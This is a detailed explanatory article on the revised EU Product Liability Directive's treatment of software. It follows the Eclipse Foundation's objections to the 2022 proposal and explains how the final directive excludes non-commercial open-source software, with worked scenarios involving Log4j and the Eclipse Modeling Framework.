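# The Eclipse Foundation and the revised EU Product Liability Directive's treatment of software

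## What did the 2022 proposal change about liability for software?

European Union law makes the manufacturer of a defective product compensate the people it harms, even if the manufacturer took every care. The EU adopted the first version of this rule in 1985, for industrially produced goods. In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a replacement that would apply the rule expressly to software. Commercial products often contain free and open-source software, which is publicly shared code that anyone may use, change and pass on. The proposal therefore raised the question of whether the author, the company that built the code into a product, or both should pay when software that was given away causes harm.

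The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, had a direct interest in how the proposal treated software. In *European Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), the foundation described itself as an international non-profit association incorporated in Belgium, with hundreds of business members and more than 400 projects, and said it is not a charity. Its *Leading open source foundation forms AISBL based in Brussels* announced the move of its legal home from the United States to Belgium (an AISBL is the Belgian legal form for an international non-profit) and named Bosch, Daimler TSS, IBM and SAP as founding members. In March 2023, the foundation objected that the proposal would make European projects liable for code they give away. The final directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

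### No-fault liability under the 1985 directive

Someone who seeks compensation from a stranger usually has to show that the stranger did something wrong. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1985) removed that requirement for defective products. Under Article 4, the injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, so a word processor that formats tables badly is not defective for that reason alone.

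The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) gave two reasons for this arrangement. Consumers would find it almost impossible to prove what went wrong inside a manufacturer's business, and producers can add the cost of liability to their prices. The second reason fits free software badly, because a project that charges nothing has no price to raise.

The 1985 directive left producers some defences. Under Article 7(c), a producer escaped liability by proving both that it had not made the product for sale or any other economic purpose and that it had not made or distributed it in the course of business. A hobbyist who gave away a program could have relied on this defence, but a company that published code as part of its work would have found it harder to do so.

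It was uncertain whether the 1985 directive applied to software. Article 2 defined a product as "all movables", a legal term for things other than land and buildings, and added that electricity counted, but it did not mention software. The reference to electricity could mean that a product need not be a solid object, or that intangible things count only when the law names them. Software inside a machine caused less trouble, because the machine was plainly a movable and the injured person could sue its producer. Apps and other programs that people obtain separately were harder to classify, and the European Commission singled them out for examination in its 2018 evaluation. The memorandum accompanying the Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) still described the position as "legally unclear".

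Most open-source licences supply the code "as is" and disclaim liability for whatever it does, but Article 12 of the 1985 directive barred producers from using any such clause against an injured person. Licences often say that their disclaimer applies only as far as the law permits. In *Product Liability Directive* (2023), the Eclipse Foundation attributed this qualification to the fact that nobody could completely waive product liability in Europe. The EU's own open-source licence, which the Open Source Initiative published as *European Union Public Licence, version 1.2* (2017), is more explicit. Article 7 provides the work "as is", and Article 8 disclaims most damages but accepts liability under statutory product liability laws so far as those laws apply to the work.

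A disclaimer could not defeat a claim under the 1985 directive, but the claim could succeed only if the directive covered the software and the Article 7(c) defence failed. A disclaimer could also still apply to losses the directive did not cover, such as a business's lost working time. Open-source developers had therefore never been wholly immune, but their exposure was uncertain. The 2022 proposal resolved much of that uncertainty in the claimant's favour.

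### What the Commission proposed

The central change was in Article 4 of the European Commission's draft, which kept "all movables" and added software to the list of things that count as products. Recital 12 gave operating systems, firmware, applications and AI systems as examples, and included software whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. (Recitals are numbered statements in the preamble of an EU law that guide interpretation, but only the articles are binding.) The Commission presented the addition of software as a clarification rather than an extension. Most of those it consulted agreed that the law should treat software as a product, though a majority of industry respondents preferred non-binding guidelines to new legislation.

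The Commission chose a middle option, which brought in standalone software that can itself cause harm, such as a medical app on a phone. A narrower option would have covered only the software and digital services that another product needs to work. A wider one would have added compensation for infringements of fundamental rights, such as discrimination by recruitment software. The Commission expected its choice to raise compensation across the EU by €0.15 million to €22.13 million a year, and producers' insurance premiums by €4.35 million to €8.69 million. Those sums are modest, but the memorandum contains no separate figure for open-source developers, whose ability to absorb a claim differs greatly from a car company's.

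The 2022 proposal treated software as a product, which made its developer a manufacturer. The draft definition of a manufacturer covered anyone who develops or produces a product, has one designed or manufactured, or markets it under their own name or trademark. It did not mention payment. Recital 12 confirmed that software developers, including providers of AI systems, should count as manufacturers.

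The draft also widened the kinds of harm covered. The 1985 directive covered death, personal injury and damage to privately used property, with a threshold of 500 ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) for property claims. The Commission dropped the threshold and added medically recognised psychological harm and the loss or corruption of data not used exclusively for professional purposes. Recital 16 gives the example of content deleted from a hard drive, and includes the cost of restoring it. Only natural persons could claim, so a company whose own database failed would have had to rely on its contracts or national law.

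Under the 2022 proposal, courts would have to consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding what safety the public may expect from a product, and recital 23 confirmed that a vulnerability can make a product defective. An attacker's involvement would not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Article 10 let manufacturers escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they first supplied the product, but not if the defect was a lack of updates that were necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for a program that was safe when released but that it later failed to update. It would not be liable for an owner's failure to install an available update. In the Commission's public consultation, 70% of respondents supported liability for missing security updates.

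The rule on components mattered most to open-source projects, because other people build their code into products. Suppose a company sells a phone app for storing family photographs, and a fault in a free compression library the app relies on ruins a user's pictures. Under the 1985 directive, the user would have had to argue both that the app was a product and that the pictures were property. The 2022 proposal made both arguments unnecessary. If the library was defective and made the app defective, Article 7 allowed the user to sue the library's manufacturer as well as the app company. Article 11 made the two jointly and severally liable, so the user could claim the whole loss from either of them. How they then divided the compensation between them depended on national law.

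Component makers had already been jointly liable with the makers of finished products since 1985. The 2022 proposal widened the definition of a component to include intangible items. It also kept a defence for component makers who could show that the fault lay in the design of the larger product or in instructions from its manufacturer. In the photograph example, that defence would help the library's developer only if, for example, the app company had designed its app in a way that made a sound library fail.

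Claimants would still have had to prove damage, defect and causation, but the proposal would have made this easier. Once a claimant had made a plausible case, a court could order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if the defendant refused. It would also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or had obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a product's technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the claimant could succeed by showing that the product had contributed to the damage and that it was likely defective or that a defect had likely caused the damage. The defendant could rebut each of these presumptions. The Commission did not propose fully reversing the burden of proof, arguing that this could hamper innovation.

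If the manufacturer was outside the EU, the proposal would also have let the injured person claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, then from a fulfilment service provider (a business that stores and ships goods for others), and finally from a distributor who failed to name a responsible party within a month. Article 13 repeated the 1985 ban on contractual exclusions, so an "as is" clause would have had no more effect against an injured consumer than before.

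### The draft exclusion for open-source software

To avoid hampering innovation or research, the Commission proposed in recital 13 to exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". Under the same recital, the rules still covered software if the supplier charged a price for it or used personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

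The draft's exclusion for non-commercial open-source software appeared only in a recital, not in the articles. Article 2, which set the draft's scope, covered its starting date, nuclear accidents and its relation to other laws. The exclusion for nuclear accidents was therefore binding, unlike the one for open-source software. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *OSS and liability in light of the new Product Liability Directive*, also pointed to the uncertainty created by the limit to non-commercial software.

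Putting the exclusion in recital 13 rather than Article 2 was a weakness, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. Article 2 applied the draft only to products placed on the market or put into service, and the definitions of both terms required a commercial activity. Even without the recital, a developer who supplied code outside any commercial activity could therefore argue from the binding text that the draft did not apply. Since the recital and the articles both relied on the term "commercial activity", moving the exclusion into Article 2 would have made it firmer but not necessarily wider.

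The Commission wrote in Recital 12 that source code is not a product because it is "pure information", which gave developers a second possible protection from liability. Source code is the text that programmers write, and in many languages another program has to translate it before a computer can run it. On this reading, a developer supplies a product by offering an installable program, but not by publishing only the source code. The protection was weak because Article 4 included "software" without any such qualification, and many projects distribute both forms. The Eclipse Foundation, for example, offers executable versions of its projects' software for download. The distinction is also hard to apply to languages such as Python, where users commonly run the source code itself.

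### Commercial activity without a price

Whether the draft applied therefore depended almost entirely on what counted as commercial. It defined making a product available on the market as supplying it commercially, whether "in return for payment or free of charge". Placing a product on the market meant making it available on the EU market for the first time. Recital 20 gave two examples of free supply that still has an economic or business character: products that a company hands out in a sponsoring campaign, and products made for a publicly funded service.

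Lawyers turn to the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) for a fuller account of the term. The guide concerns product safety rather than liability. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, describes it as not legally binding but key to interpreting EU product rules. The guide is relevant to the liability proposal because the Commission took the proposal's definitions of "manufacturer" and "placing on the market" from the same 2008 decision the guide relies on.

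The guide defines commercial activity as "providing goods in a business related context". Non-profit organisations can meet that definition, depending on the individual case. Relevant factors include how regularly the supplier provides products, the characteristics of the product and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should not, in principle, count. The guide does not name price as a factor, and giving a product away can be enough to place it on the market. A student who uploads a small program once would very probably fall outside the definition. An association of companies that releases professional software on a fixed schedule has a much weaker case for falling outside it, even if it never charges for copies.

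## Why did the Eclipse Foundation think open-source developers would become liable?

Mike Milinkovich, the foundation's executive director, set out its objection in a blog post on 10 March 2023. He supported the law's aim of protecting consumers from poor software, but he thought the companies that deliver products to consumers should be liable, not developers who give their code away and take no share of the profits. Milinkovich had been studying the proposal for only a couple of weeks and kept thinking of new difficult cases, so he asked readers to point out any errors.

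The argument in the Eclipse Foundation's post has five premises. Software would be a product, and its developer would be a manufacturer. The manufacturer of a defective component would be jointly and severally liable with the company that built it into a product. Developers could not disclaim that liability in a licence. Finally, the draft exclusion for non-commercial open-source software would not protect developers, because much open source counts as commercial. The wording of the 2022 proposal supports the first four premises, apart from a gap for source code. The fifth, about commercial activity, was much less certain.

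### Products, manufacturers and licences

The gap comes from recital 12's statement that source code is not a product. Taylor Wessing took this exclusion to apply "under any circumstances". Milinkovich quoted the recital without discussing the exclusion, which would not have helped in either of his examples, where a company downloads a compiled, ready-to-run file. The same recital described software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", as a compiled file can.

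A project could have stopped supplying compiled files and left the compiling to the companies that use its code. But many companies fetch compiled components automatically when they build their software, so the project would have become harder to use.

The Eclipse Foundation had good reason to expect that it would count as a manufacturer. In a January 2023 post about the draft Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's proposed cybersecurity law for hardware and software, it explained that it claims the trademark rights for each of its projects and markets the executable versions as its own works. This fits the liability proposal's definition of a manufacturer. The foundation estimated that its projects publish several hundred releases a year. If the liability law covered them, a defect in any release could have led to a claim for up to ten years after it came out, or fifteen for injuries that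 are slow to appear.

Being a small non-profit would not have reduced this exposure. The European Commission chose not to exempt even the smallest businesses, because it thought an injured person's compensation should not depend on the size of the liable company. The proposal also barred national laws from capping compensation.

Projects could not have avoided liability by rewriting their licences either. In February 2023 the open-source developer Brian Behlendorf suggested on an Open Source Initiative mailing list that licences drop the words "unless required by applicable law" from their disclaimers and end the rights of any user who could not honour the disclaimers in full. Milinkovich replied in *Reconsidering the "unless required by applicable law" clauses on warranties and limitations* (2023) that exposure to claims in Europe would increase "regardless of what is in the licenses". He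 could not say by how much, because he understood that EU law was partly catching up with countries such as Germany.

Milinkovich was right that no disclaimer would have protected a project from a claim by the injured person. A disclaimer might still have protected the project if the company that paid the compensation tried to recover some of it from the project.

### When free software counts as commercial

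Milinkovich called the exclusion's limit to non-commercial activity a "fatal flaw", but the March post did not explain why free software would count as commercial. It referred readers to another author's article instead. The foundation had given its own reasons in January, when it assumed that its projects were commercial for the purposes of the draft CRA:

- The foundation is an association of hundreds of business members and not a charity.
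- Hobbyists develop only some of its projects. The developers are commonly full-time employees of member companies, or people who make a living from consulting related to the projects.
- The projects largely aim to produce software that businesses can adopt immediately, either inside a commercial product or for their employees' daily work.
- The projects supply software regularly. The Eclipse IDE, a program for writing other programs, had not missed a release date in over 15 years.
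- The software is as good as commercial software.

Several of these reasons are based on the Blue Guide's tests for commercial activity. The regular releases and the focus on business users are strong evidence of such activity, but the software's quality is weaker evidence because volunteers also write excellent programs.

The January post explicitly did not cover product liability, but its reasoning applies fairly well to it, because the exclusions in both drafts depended on commercial activity. The reasoning applies less well to other projects, such as a library that two volunteers maintain in the evenings, which has no business members, paid developers or release schedule. The five reasons therefore show that the Eclipse Foundation was exposed to liability, but not that the exclusion was useless to open source in general.

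A foundation whose status was unclear might also have had to prove that its activity was not commercial. Under Article 10, a manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that it had not placed the product on the market, which by definition meant supplying it commercially. A court might have treated a foundation's non-commercial status as part of this defence.

In February 2023, a month before the March post, a Commission official discussed this question with developers at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels. Omar Ennaji, a legal and policy officer in the Commission's industry department, presented the liability proposal in a session called *How regulating software for the European market could impact FOSS*. He said that selling software was a commercial activity, and so was providing services to a company that uses it. Both examples, he said, came from court judgments. Recital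 13 did not mention services.

Ennaji was more reassuring about hobbyists, saying the law would not cover someone who wrote open-source software on the couch on a Sunday. If a big company then put that code into its product, the company, not the developer, would be carrying out the commercial activity. But developers who made money from the software themselves, in any way, would be acting commercially.

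That left many professional projects at risk. Maarten Aertsen told the same session that his employer, NLnet Labs, is a charity with 15 staff that gives away software for the internet's domain name system. Network operators pay it for support because they want the software to remain available. Aertsen was discussing the draft CRA, which named paid technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity, but Ennaji's remark about services suggests a similar result under the liability proposal. Aertsen pointed out that the two drafts gave different examples of commercial activity. Ennaji replied that courts weigh several elements together, and that almost 40 years of case law had not produced a specific line. He also said it would be difficult to use a single law to change a definition that all EU product laws share.

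Ennaji's remarks did not bind any court, but they show that the foundation's reading was reasonable, since Ennaji, the official presenting the proposal, described commercial activity in similarly broad terms. Ennaji also stressed that a developer within the law's scope would not automatically be liable, because nobody can expect software to be free of bugs.

### Log4j and the Eclipse Modeling Framework

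Milinkovich worked through two imaginary claims to see who would pay. In the first, a consumer in Europe loses data because of a vulnerability in Wizbang, a product made by a fictional German company, BigCo. Wizbang contains Log4j, a free library that programs use to record events. The vulnerability is Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. The US-based Apache Software Foundation makes Log4j, and BigCo downloaded it from Maven Central, an online repository controlled by another US organisation, Sonatype.

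Milinkovich concluded that BigCo would be liable, both as the manufacturer of Wizbang and as the importer of Log4j. He regarded Apache as the manufacturer of the component, but thought it would not be liable because it had no legal presence in Europe. He thought Sonatype, a distributor, would not be liable either, because liability would fall on the importer first.

The second scenario is the same except that the defective component is the Eclipse Modeling Framework, which the Eclipse Foundation supplies from Belgium. Milinkovich concluded that BigCo and the foundation would be jointly and severally liable, so the consumer could claim the whole loss from the foundation, even though BigCo had chosen the component and earned money from the product.

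The harm is identical in both scenarios and both components are free, so the only relevant difference is where the supplier is based. Milinkovich inferred that the proposal would put European projects, communities and foundations at a disadvantage to their international peers, and assumed the Commission had not intended this. If he was right about the disadvantage, the foundation had made itself easier to hold liable by moving its legal home from the United States to Belgium.

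### Did the proposal free developers outside the EU?

Milinkovich was right about BigCo, which would have been liable as Wizbang's manufacturer whether or not it was also an importer. He was probably right about Sonatype too, because the consumer already knew about BigCo and Sonatype, as a distributor, could have avoided liability by naming its own supplier, Apache.

Milinkovich's conclusion about Apache does not fit the text. He read Article 7 as making the manufacturer liable if it was European, and otherwise the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. But the first paragraph made the manufacturer of a defective component liable wherever it was based. The Commission's definitions required importers and authorised representatives to be established in the EU, but included no such requirement for a manufacturer or for an economic operator, the draft's general term for the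 businesses that could be liable.

The second paragraph of Article 7 also made the importer and the authorised representative liable when the manufacturer was outside the EU, without releasing the manufacturer. The Commission explained in recital 27 that it wanted injured people to have "an enforceable claim" in such cases, which makes sense if the foreign manufacturer is liable but hard to pursue. The Commission also wrote in the memorandum accompanying the proposal that the rules would encourage non-EU manufacturers to supply only safe products "in order to avoid incurring liability". That would make little sense if those manufacturers could not be liable.

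Overeinder, Goslings and Carolina reached the same conclusion in *The EU regulating (open source) software*, their slides for an internet operators' meeting in May 2023. In the part on liability, the lawyer Robert Carolina imagined a Californian car imported by an Irish company. The car's driving software comes from an English company and contains security software from a company in a fictional country outside the EU. A misplaced semicolon in the security software lets a hacker take control of the car and injure a passer-by in Ireland.

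Carolina thought that the importer and the carmaker would be strictly liable under the 1985 directive, but not the two software companies, because he did not consider software a product under that law. He thought all four would be liable under the 2022 proposal, although three of them were outside the EU. He did not address whether the security software was free or non-commercial, so his example is relevant only to how a company's location affects its liability.

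Location would still have affected enforcement. A consumer who won against Apache in a European court might have had to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. A judgment against the Eclipse Foundation would have been easier to enforce because EU countries generally recognise each other's civil judgments.

In most cases the consumer would probably have sued BigCo, which made the product and was the easiest to find. The difference between Apache and Eclipse would have become serious if BigCo had gone bankrupt. Eclipse, a Belgian foundation, could then have faced the whole claim at home, while a claimant might have decided that pursuing Apache was not worth the cost. European projects were therefore at a disadvantage because suing abroad is difficult, not because foreign developers were exempt. Projects elsewhere also had less reason to feel safe than Milinkovich suggested.

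### Chemicals, car brakes and the remedy

Milinkovich thought the word "component" gave lawmakers the wrong picture of open-source software. A braking system is a component with one purpose, and its maker knows it will go into a car. He compared open-source software to an input in a chemical process, such as acetate or sulphuric acid, which buyers use for many purposes that the supplier does not choose.

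Milinkovich's example was the Eclipse IDE platform, which developers designed for building desktop programming tools. Other people have since used it in scientific instruments on the International Space Station, to control medical imaging devices and to run major railway networks. An open-source licence cannot forbid such uses, because open-source software is by definition available for any use. He concluded that software becomes critical only when someone uses it, so liability should rest with the organisation that puts it into a product and supplies that product to a consumer.

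The comparison works well for unexpected uses. If a company builds a desktop tool into a medical device and the device fails because the tool was unsuitable, the company made the mistake. The proposal already partly protected the tool's developer in such cases. Courts would have considered a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective, and component makers would have had a defence if the fault lay in the design of the larger product.

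It works less well for a flaw in the component itself. A supplier of contaminated acid cannot fairly blame the factory that bought it, and the 1985 directive already made producers of defective raw materials liable. Log4Shell resembles contamination because the vulnerability was in Log4j before BigCo used it. Milinkovich's point about profits is stronger in such cases, because a free project, unlike a chemical company, cannot pass on the cost of claims.

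He wanted to strengthen the exclusion for open-source software and make it "much clearer", but he did not propose any wording. Clarity alone might not have helped the foundation, because a precise definition of commercial activity could have clearly brought its projects under the law. His reasoning required a different test, under which publishing open-source software would not create liability but using it in a product would.

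At FOSDEM, Benjamin Bögel, who presented the draft CRA for the Commission, had argued against excluding all open-source software from that law because he thought this would give makers of proprietary software an incentive to switch to open source to avoid the rules. Milinkovich's test would largely meet that objection, since a company that supplied an open-source product to consumers would remain liable. The test is harder to apply when a project supplies its software directly to users. If someone installs the Eclipse IDE at home and a defect destroys their family photographs, the foundation itself has supplied the finished program. Either the foundation is liable even though it charged nothing, or the user has no claim under the directive.

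## What does the final directive exclude, and who pays when free software causes harm?

Milinkovich wanted liability to rest with the organisation that builds open-source software into a product and supplies it to a consumer. The final directive places it there only when the software's own supplier acts non-commercially. Article 2(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) excludes open-source software if either its development or its supply is non-commercial. A company that puts such software into its product is liable if a defect in the software causes harm. The directive still does not define commercial activity, so a foundation with business members is less certain than a hobbyist that the exclusion covers it.

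### From the draft to the final text

In spring 2023 the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the Python programming language, published an article about problems it saw in the liability proposal and the draft CRA. Karen Melchior, a Danish member of the European Parliament and one of her political group's two representatives on the liability law, shared its concerns. In *You spoke, and we heard you*, she called it unfair to hold any open-source developer liable for code provided to everyone for free. Her amendments would have made a company responsible by default for the security of the open-source code it used. A company that could not manage this could pay the developer or someone else for support.

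Melchior also wanted a clear exemption for online code repositories, but she accepted that the operator of an open-source service should be liable if it collected user data to sell to advertisers. She had published her amendments to the draft CRA but was still finalising those to the liability proposal, which she promised would mirror the first set.

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a campaign group, objected to the commercial-activity test. In August 2023, FSFE's *Liability, Interoperability & Free Software in EU* argued that the test would leave out much of the software that organisations deploy, while burdening small and non-profit projects with major costs. The group wanted to move liability from developers of free software to those who deploy it, a position close to Milinkovich's.

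Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached agreement on 14 December 2023. They kept the commercial-activity test, so neither FSFE's request nor Melchior's broadest statement of principle became law, but they added protection for contributors, repositories and non-profits. Melchior credited the Python Software Foundation's article and the many developers who had contacted her. Neither she nor FSFE mentioned the Eclipse Foundation, so their accounts do not show that it influenced the change.

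At FOSDEM's *CRA & PLD* panel in February 2024, Cheuk Ting Ho, a director of the Python Software Foundation, described a common fear among developers that a stranger will use their hobby project in a car and the car will hit someone. Maarten Aertsen, who chaired the panel, asked why the liability directive had only about one and a half recitals on open source when the CRA had seven or eight. Omar Ennaji, the Commission official who had worked on the directive, replied that it covers every kind of product and could not contain a special regime for one of them. He added that the directive did not apply to anything supplied outside a commercial activity anyway.

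Some developers remained unsure that any exemption existed. On 5 August 2024, Christian Horchert wrote on the Eclipse Foundation's regulation mailing list that recital 14 exempted open-source software. Olle Johansson, who had not read the text, recalled "a pretty strong voice" at FOSDEM denying that there were any exemptions. Horchert replied that the exclusion had been in the proposal since 2022, and that the person who denied it was either uninformed or spreading fear. In the thread *Manufacturer's responsibility*, Murray asked where to find a clean copy of the directive, and Sebrechts posted recitals 14 and 15.

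Horchert was right about the 2022 proposal. Johansson did not name the speaker, but Ennaji's remark about a special regime could have left that impression. These messages relied on non-binding recitals and did not mention the binding Article 2(2).

### What recitals 14 and 15 add

In the version of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) prepared for adoption that September, Recital 14 covers only software that anyone may freely use, change and pass on. A licence that lets people read the code but forbids commercial use would therefore probably not qualify.

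Developing such software, or contributing to it, does not count as making it available on the market. This protects a programmer who sends a correction to someone else's project, and it helps projects whose contributors write code as part of their paid jobs. Article 2(2) excludes such software if it is developed *or* supplied outside a commercial activity, so a foundation can argue that its own non-commercial supply is enough for the exclusion, even if companies paid for the programming. Read literally, the "or" would also exclude a hobbyist's program that a company later sells, but recital 14 rules this out by applying the directive to software supplied for a price.

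Placing software on an open repository does not count as making it available on the market unless it happens in the course of a commercial activity. So a company cannot avoid liability simply by uploading its commercial product to one.

The sentence on non-profits is circular. Under it, a non-profit that supplies open-source software does not, in principle, do so in a "business-related context" unless it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. But the Blue Guide defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context.

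The words "in principle" still have some value because they make non-commercial supply the normal case for a non-profit. A claimant should therefore have to point to something about the supply that makes it commercial. The 2022 proposal had no such default for foundations.

Recital 14 keeps the draft's two examples of commercial supply: software supplied for a price, and software supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for anything beyond security, compatibility or interoperability.

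Under Recital 15, which is new, if a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product, an injured person can hold the manufacturer, but not the software's developer, liable for defects in the software. The reason given is that the developer never placed a product or component on the market.

Moving the exclusion into Article 2 made it binding and may also help a foundation in court. Article 11(1)(a), like the draft, puts the burden on manufacturers to prove that they did not place the product on the market. Article 2(2), which determines whether the directive applies at all, imposes no such burden. A foundation would therefore do better to rely on Article 2(2), although national procedural rules may still require it to produce evidence about how it operates.

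The draft's second possible protection, for source code, remains only in Recital 13, which now refers to "the mere source code of software" as information rather than a product. A project that publishes only source code can use this argument even if its activity is commercial, but the argument is still weak for the same reasons as in the draft.

### Log4j and the Eclipse Modeling Framework under the final text

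In Milinkovich's first scenario, a vulnerability in Log4j causes a consumer to lose data while using Wizbang, a product made by the German company BigCo. If BigCo sells Wizbang after the new rules begin to apply, Article 8(1) makes it liable, as the manufacturer, for defective components that it chose to integrate. Apache, the American foundation that supplies Log4j, is not liable under the directive if it acts outside a commercial activity.

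Sonatype, which controls the repository, is a company, so the recital on open repositories might not protect it. It would probably still not be liable, because Article 8(3) makes distributors liable only as a last resort and the consumer already knows about BigCo.

Replacing Log4j with the Eclipse Modeling Framework does not change the result. BigCo pays, and the Eclipse Foundation does not if its supply is non-commercial. In that case, the consumer can no longer claim the whole loss from the foundation, as Milinkovich feared they could. BigCo cannot use the directive to recover the money from the foundation either, because Article 14 allows recovery only from other businesses liable under Article 8.

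If both foundations were acting commercially, they would be liable alongside BigCo. Article 8(1)(c) makes the EU importer of a foreign product liable "without prejudice to the liability of that manufacturer", so Apache's location outside the EU would not exempt it. Milinkovich had misread the proposal on this point.

The proposal let consumers claim for lost data that they used partly for work, but Article 6 of the final directive covers only data they do not use for professional purposes. A self-employed designer could therefore claim for lost family photographs, but not for a folder of images used both at home and for clients. Under recital 20, there may also be no financial loss to compensate if the owner can restore the files from a backup at no cost.

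The exclusion protects developers, but it can leave injured people with nobody to claim from under the directive. This may happen to the consumer if BigCo goes bankrupt. Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate people in this position through special schemes, but does not require them to. Someone who installs the Eclipse IDE at home and loses files because of a defect could also have nobody to claim from. No company has built the program into another product, so no manufacturer is liable under the directive if the foundation's supply is non-commercial.

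The exclusion protects developers only from the directive's no-fault liability. Article 2(4) preserves national rules on contracts and on fault, so an excluded developer who carelessly or deliberately caused harm might still be liable under those rules.

### Support contracts, donations and other borderline cases

Recital 14 deals with prices and personal data but does not mention support services, donations or membership fees. No court has ruled on the new text, so any answer about how it treats these is a prediction.

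NLnet Labs, the charity whose free software helps run the internet's domain name system, earns money by selling support. It has two good arguments for exclusion. Recital 14 refers to charging a price for software, but NLnet Labs charges for support, and as a non-profit it benefits from the words "in principle". However, Ennaji said in 2023 that providing services to a company that uses the software is a commercial activity. A court could treat the copies used by paying customers as commercial and the free downloads as non-commercial, but both groups may run the same release. Such a charity seems more likely than not to qualify for the exclusion. A for-profit company that gives away a library in order to sell support for it has a much weaker case.

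Dual licensing is easier to classify. A company offers the same code under a free open-source licence and under a paid one for customers who want different terms. The paid version falls under the directive because the company supplies it for a price. The free version probably does too if it serves to attract paying customers. Recital 26 treats products given away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial, and a free edition that promotes a paid one has a similar purpose.

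A genuine donation is not a price, because the donor would receive the software anyway. A project that lets people download its code only after they "donate" is charging for it. Large, regular gifts from companies are harder to classify. FSFE warned that under the Parliament's position on the CRA, regular corporate donations could turn non-profit work into a commercial activity. The liability directive has no such rule, but it does not exclude that conclusion either. A company that pays a project for particular features looks more like a customer than a donor.

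Many programs send their developers information about how people use them, known as telemetry. If this includes personal data, the exclusion depends on how the developer uses it. A developer may use crash reports to repair security flaws without losing the exclusion, but using them to decide which new features to build goes beyond the three permitted purposes, and selling them to advertisers clearly does. Properly anonymous statistics do not affect the exclusion, because they are not personal data.

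A small change of wording may help projects whose telemetry is optional. The version Sebrechts posted, which the Parliament had approved in March 2024, referred to software supplied for a price "or personal data are used" for other purposes. The version prepared for adoption refers to software supplied in exchange for a price "or for personal data". The later wording covers only data that users give in return for the software, so if they can refuse and still use the program, the developer can argue that there was no exchange. But the change could just be better drafting, and a court might not give it much weight.

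The Eclipse Foundation itself is the hardest case. It is a non-profit, and because anyone can download its software without being a member, its membership fees are not obviously a price for that software. These facts and the words "in principle" put it in a better position than it had under the proposal. But the foundation had described its business members, regular releases and commercial users as reasons to assume that its projects were commercial, and the final directive does not say that these features no longer matter.

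Courts also have a reason to look behind an organisation's non-profit status. At the FOSDEM panel in 2024, an audience member from a German open-source company worried that large technology companies would put their code into non-profits to avoid the CRA's costs. Companies could be tempted to do the same under the liability directive. A foundation that many competing companies govern together, and that releases its software to everyone, is easier to defend than one that a single company created to distribute its own product. The Eclipse Foundation seems likely to qualify for the exclusion when it gives software away, but this is not certain.

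### Suppliers who remain within the directive

A developer acting commercially faces much the same liability as under the proposal. Under Article 8(1)(b), the manufacturer of a defective component is liable if the component made a larger product defective and the maker of that product integrated it or agreed to its integration. Article 12(1) keeps joint and several liability, and Article 15 keeps the ban on contractual exclusions, so an "as is" clause still does not protect the developer against a consumer's claim.

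The component maker can still argue that the defect was due to the larger product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. Article 11(1)(a) provides another defence, that the component maker did not place the product on the market. The official reasoning behind Germany's bill applies this defence to cases where someone removed a product from the production process against the manufacturer's will. On that view, it would not help a developer who deliberately published the software.

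The European Parliament and Council added a limited protection for small software companies in Article 12(2). Suppose a company with a handful of employees sells a software library to a carmaker, and a defect in the library injures a driver. If the carmaker compensates the driver, it would normally try to recover some of the money from the developer. It cannot do so if the developer was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the library on the market and the carmaker had agreed by contract to waive its right to recover from the developer.

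The carmaker must agree to the waiver, and a small developer may not have the bargaining power to get it. Developers also have to count the staff and finances of partner and linked companies when checking whether they are small enough to qualify. Most importantly, the waiver does not bind the injured driver, who can still claim the whole loss directly from the developer. It is unclear whether the general disclaimer in an open-source licence would count as a waiver, so a specific clause in a signed contract would be safer.

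Ennaji told the FOSDEM audience in 2024 that most of them would never face a claim, because developers can correct software with an update before it causes harm. However, an update to a library protects consumers only after product makers install it in their own products. He also confirmed that the directive does not require developers to buy insurance.

### Application dates and national laws

The new directive replaces the 1985 one on 9 December 2026, but the old rules still govern products placed on the market before that date. A consumer harmed by a copy of Wizbang sold in 2021, when Log4Shell became public, could not use the new law.

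Under the original text, neither the new directive nor the 1985 one covered products first placed on the market on 9 December 2026. Article 2(1) applied the new directive to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while Article 21 kept the 1985 directive for products placed on the market before that date. A correction published on 7 May 2026 changed Article 2(1) to "after 8 December 2026" to include them.

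Each member state must also write the directive into its national law by 9 December. Article 3 bars them from making the rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it. At FOSDEM, Ennaji said the Commission would check each national law and could take a government to court if its law did not match the directive.

The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), excludes non-commercial open-source software in two places. Section 2 removes it from the definition of a product. Section 4 adds that the software's manufacturer is not liable when someone else builds the software into a product as a component. Section 4 is useful because the bill can make a component's supplier liable even if the component is not itself a product, as with a digital service. It also puts the result described in the directive's recital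 15 into the binding text.

The German government says in its official reasoning that non-profits do not, in principle, supply open-source software as part of a business activity. It gives charging a price and taking personal data as examples of what would make the supply a business activity, but leaves out the circular exception in recital 14. This reading favours the Eclipse Foundation, but official reasoning is not binding law, and a Belgian court would not have to follow it.

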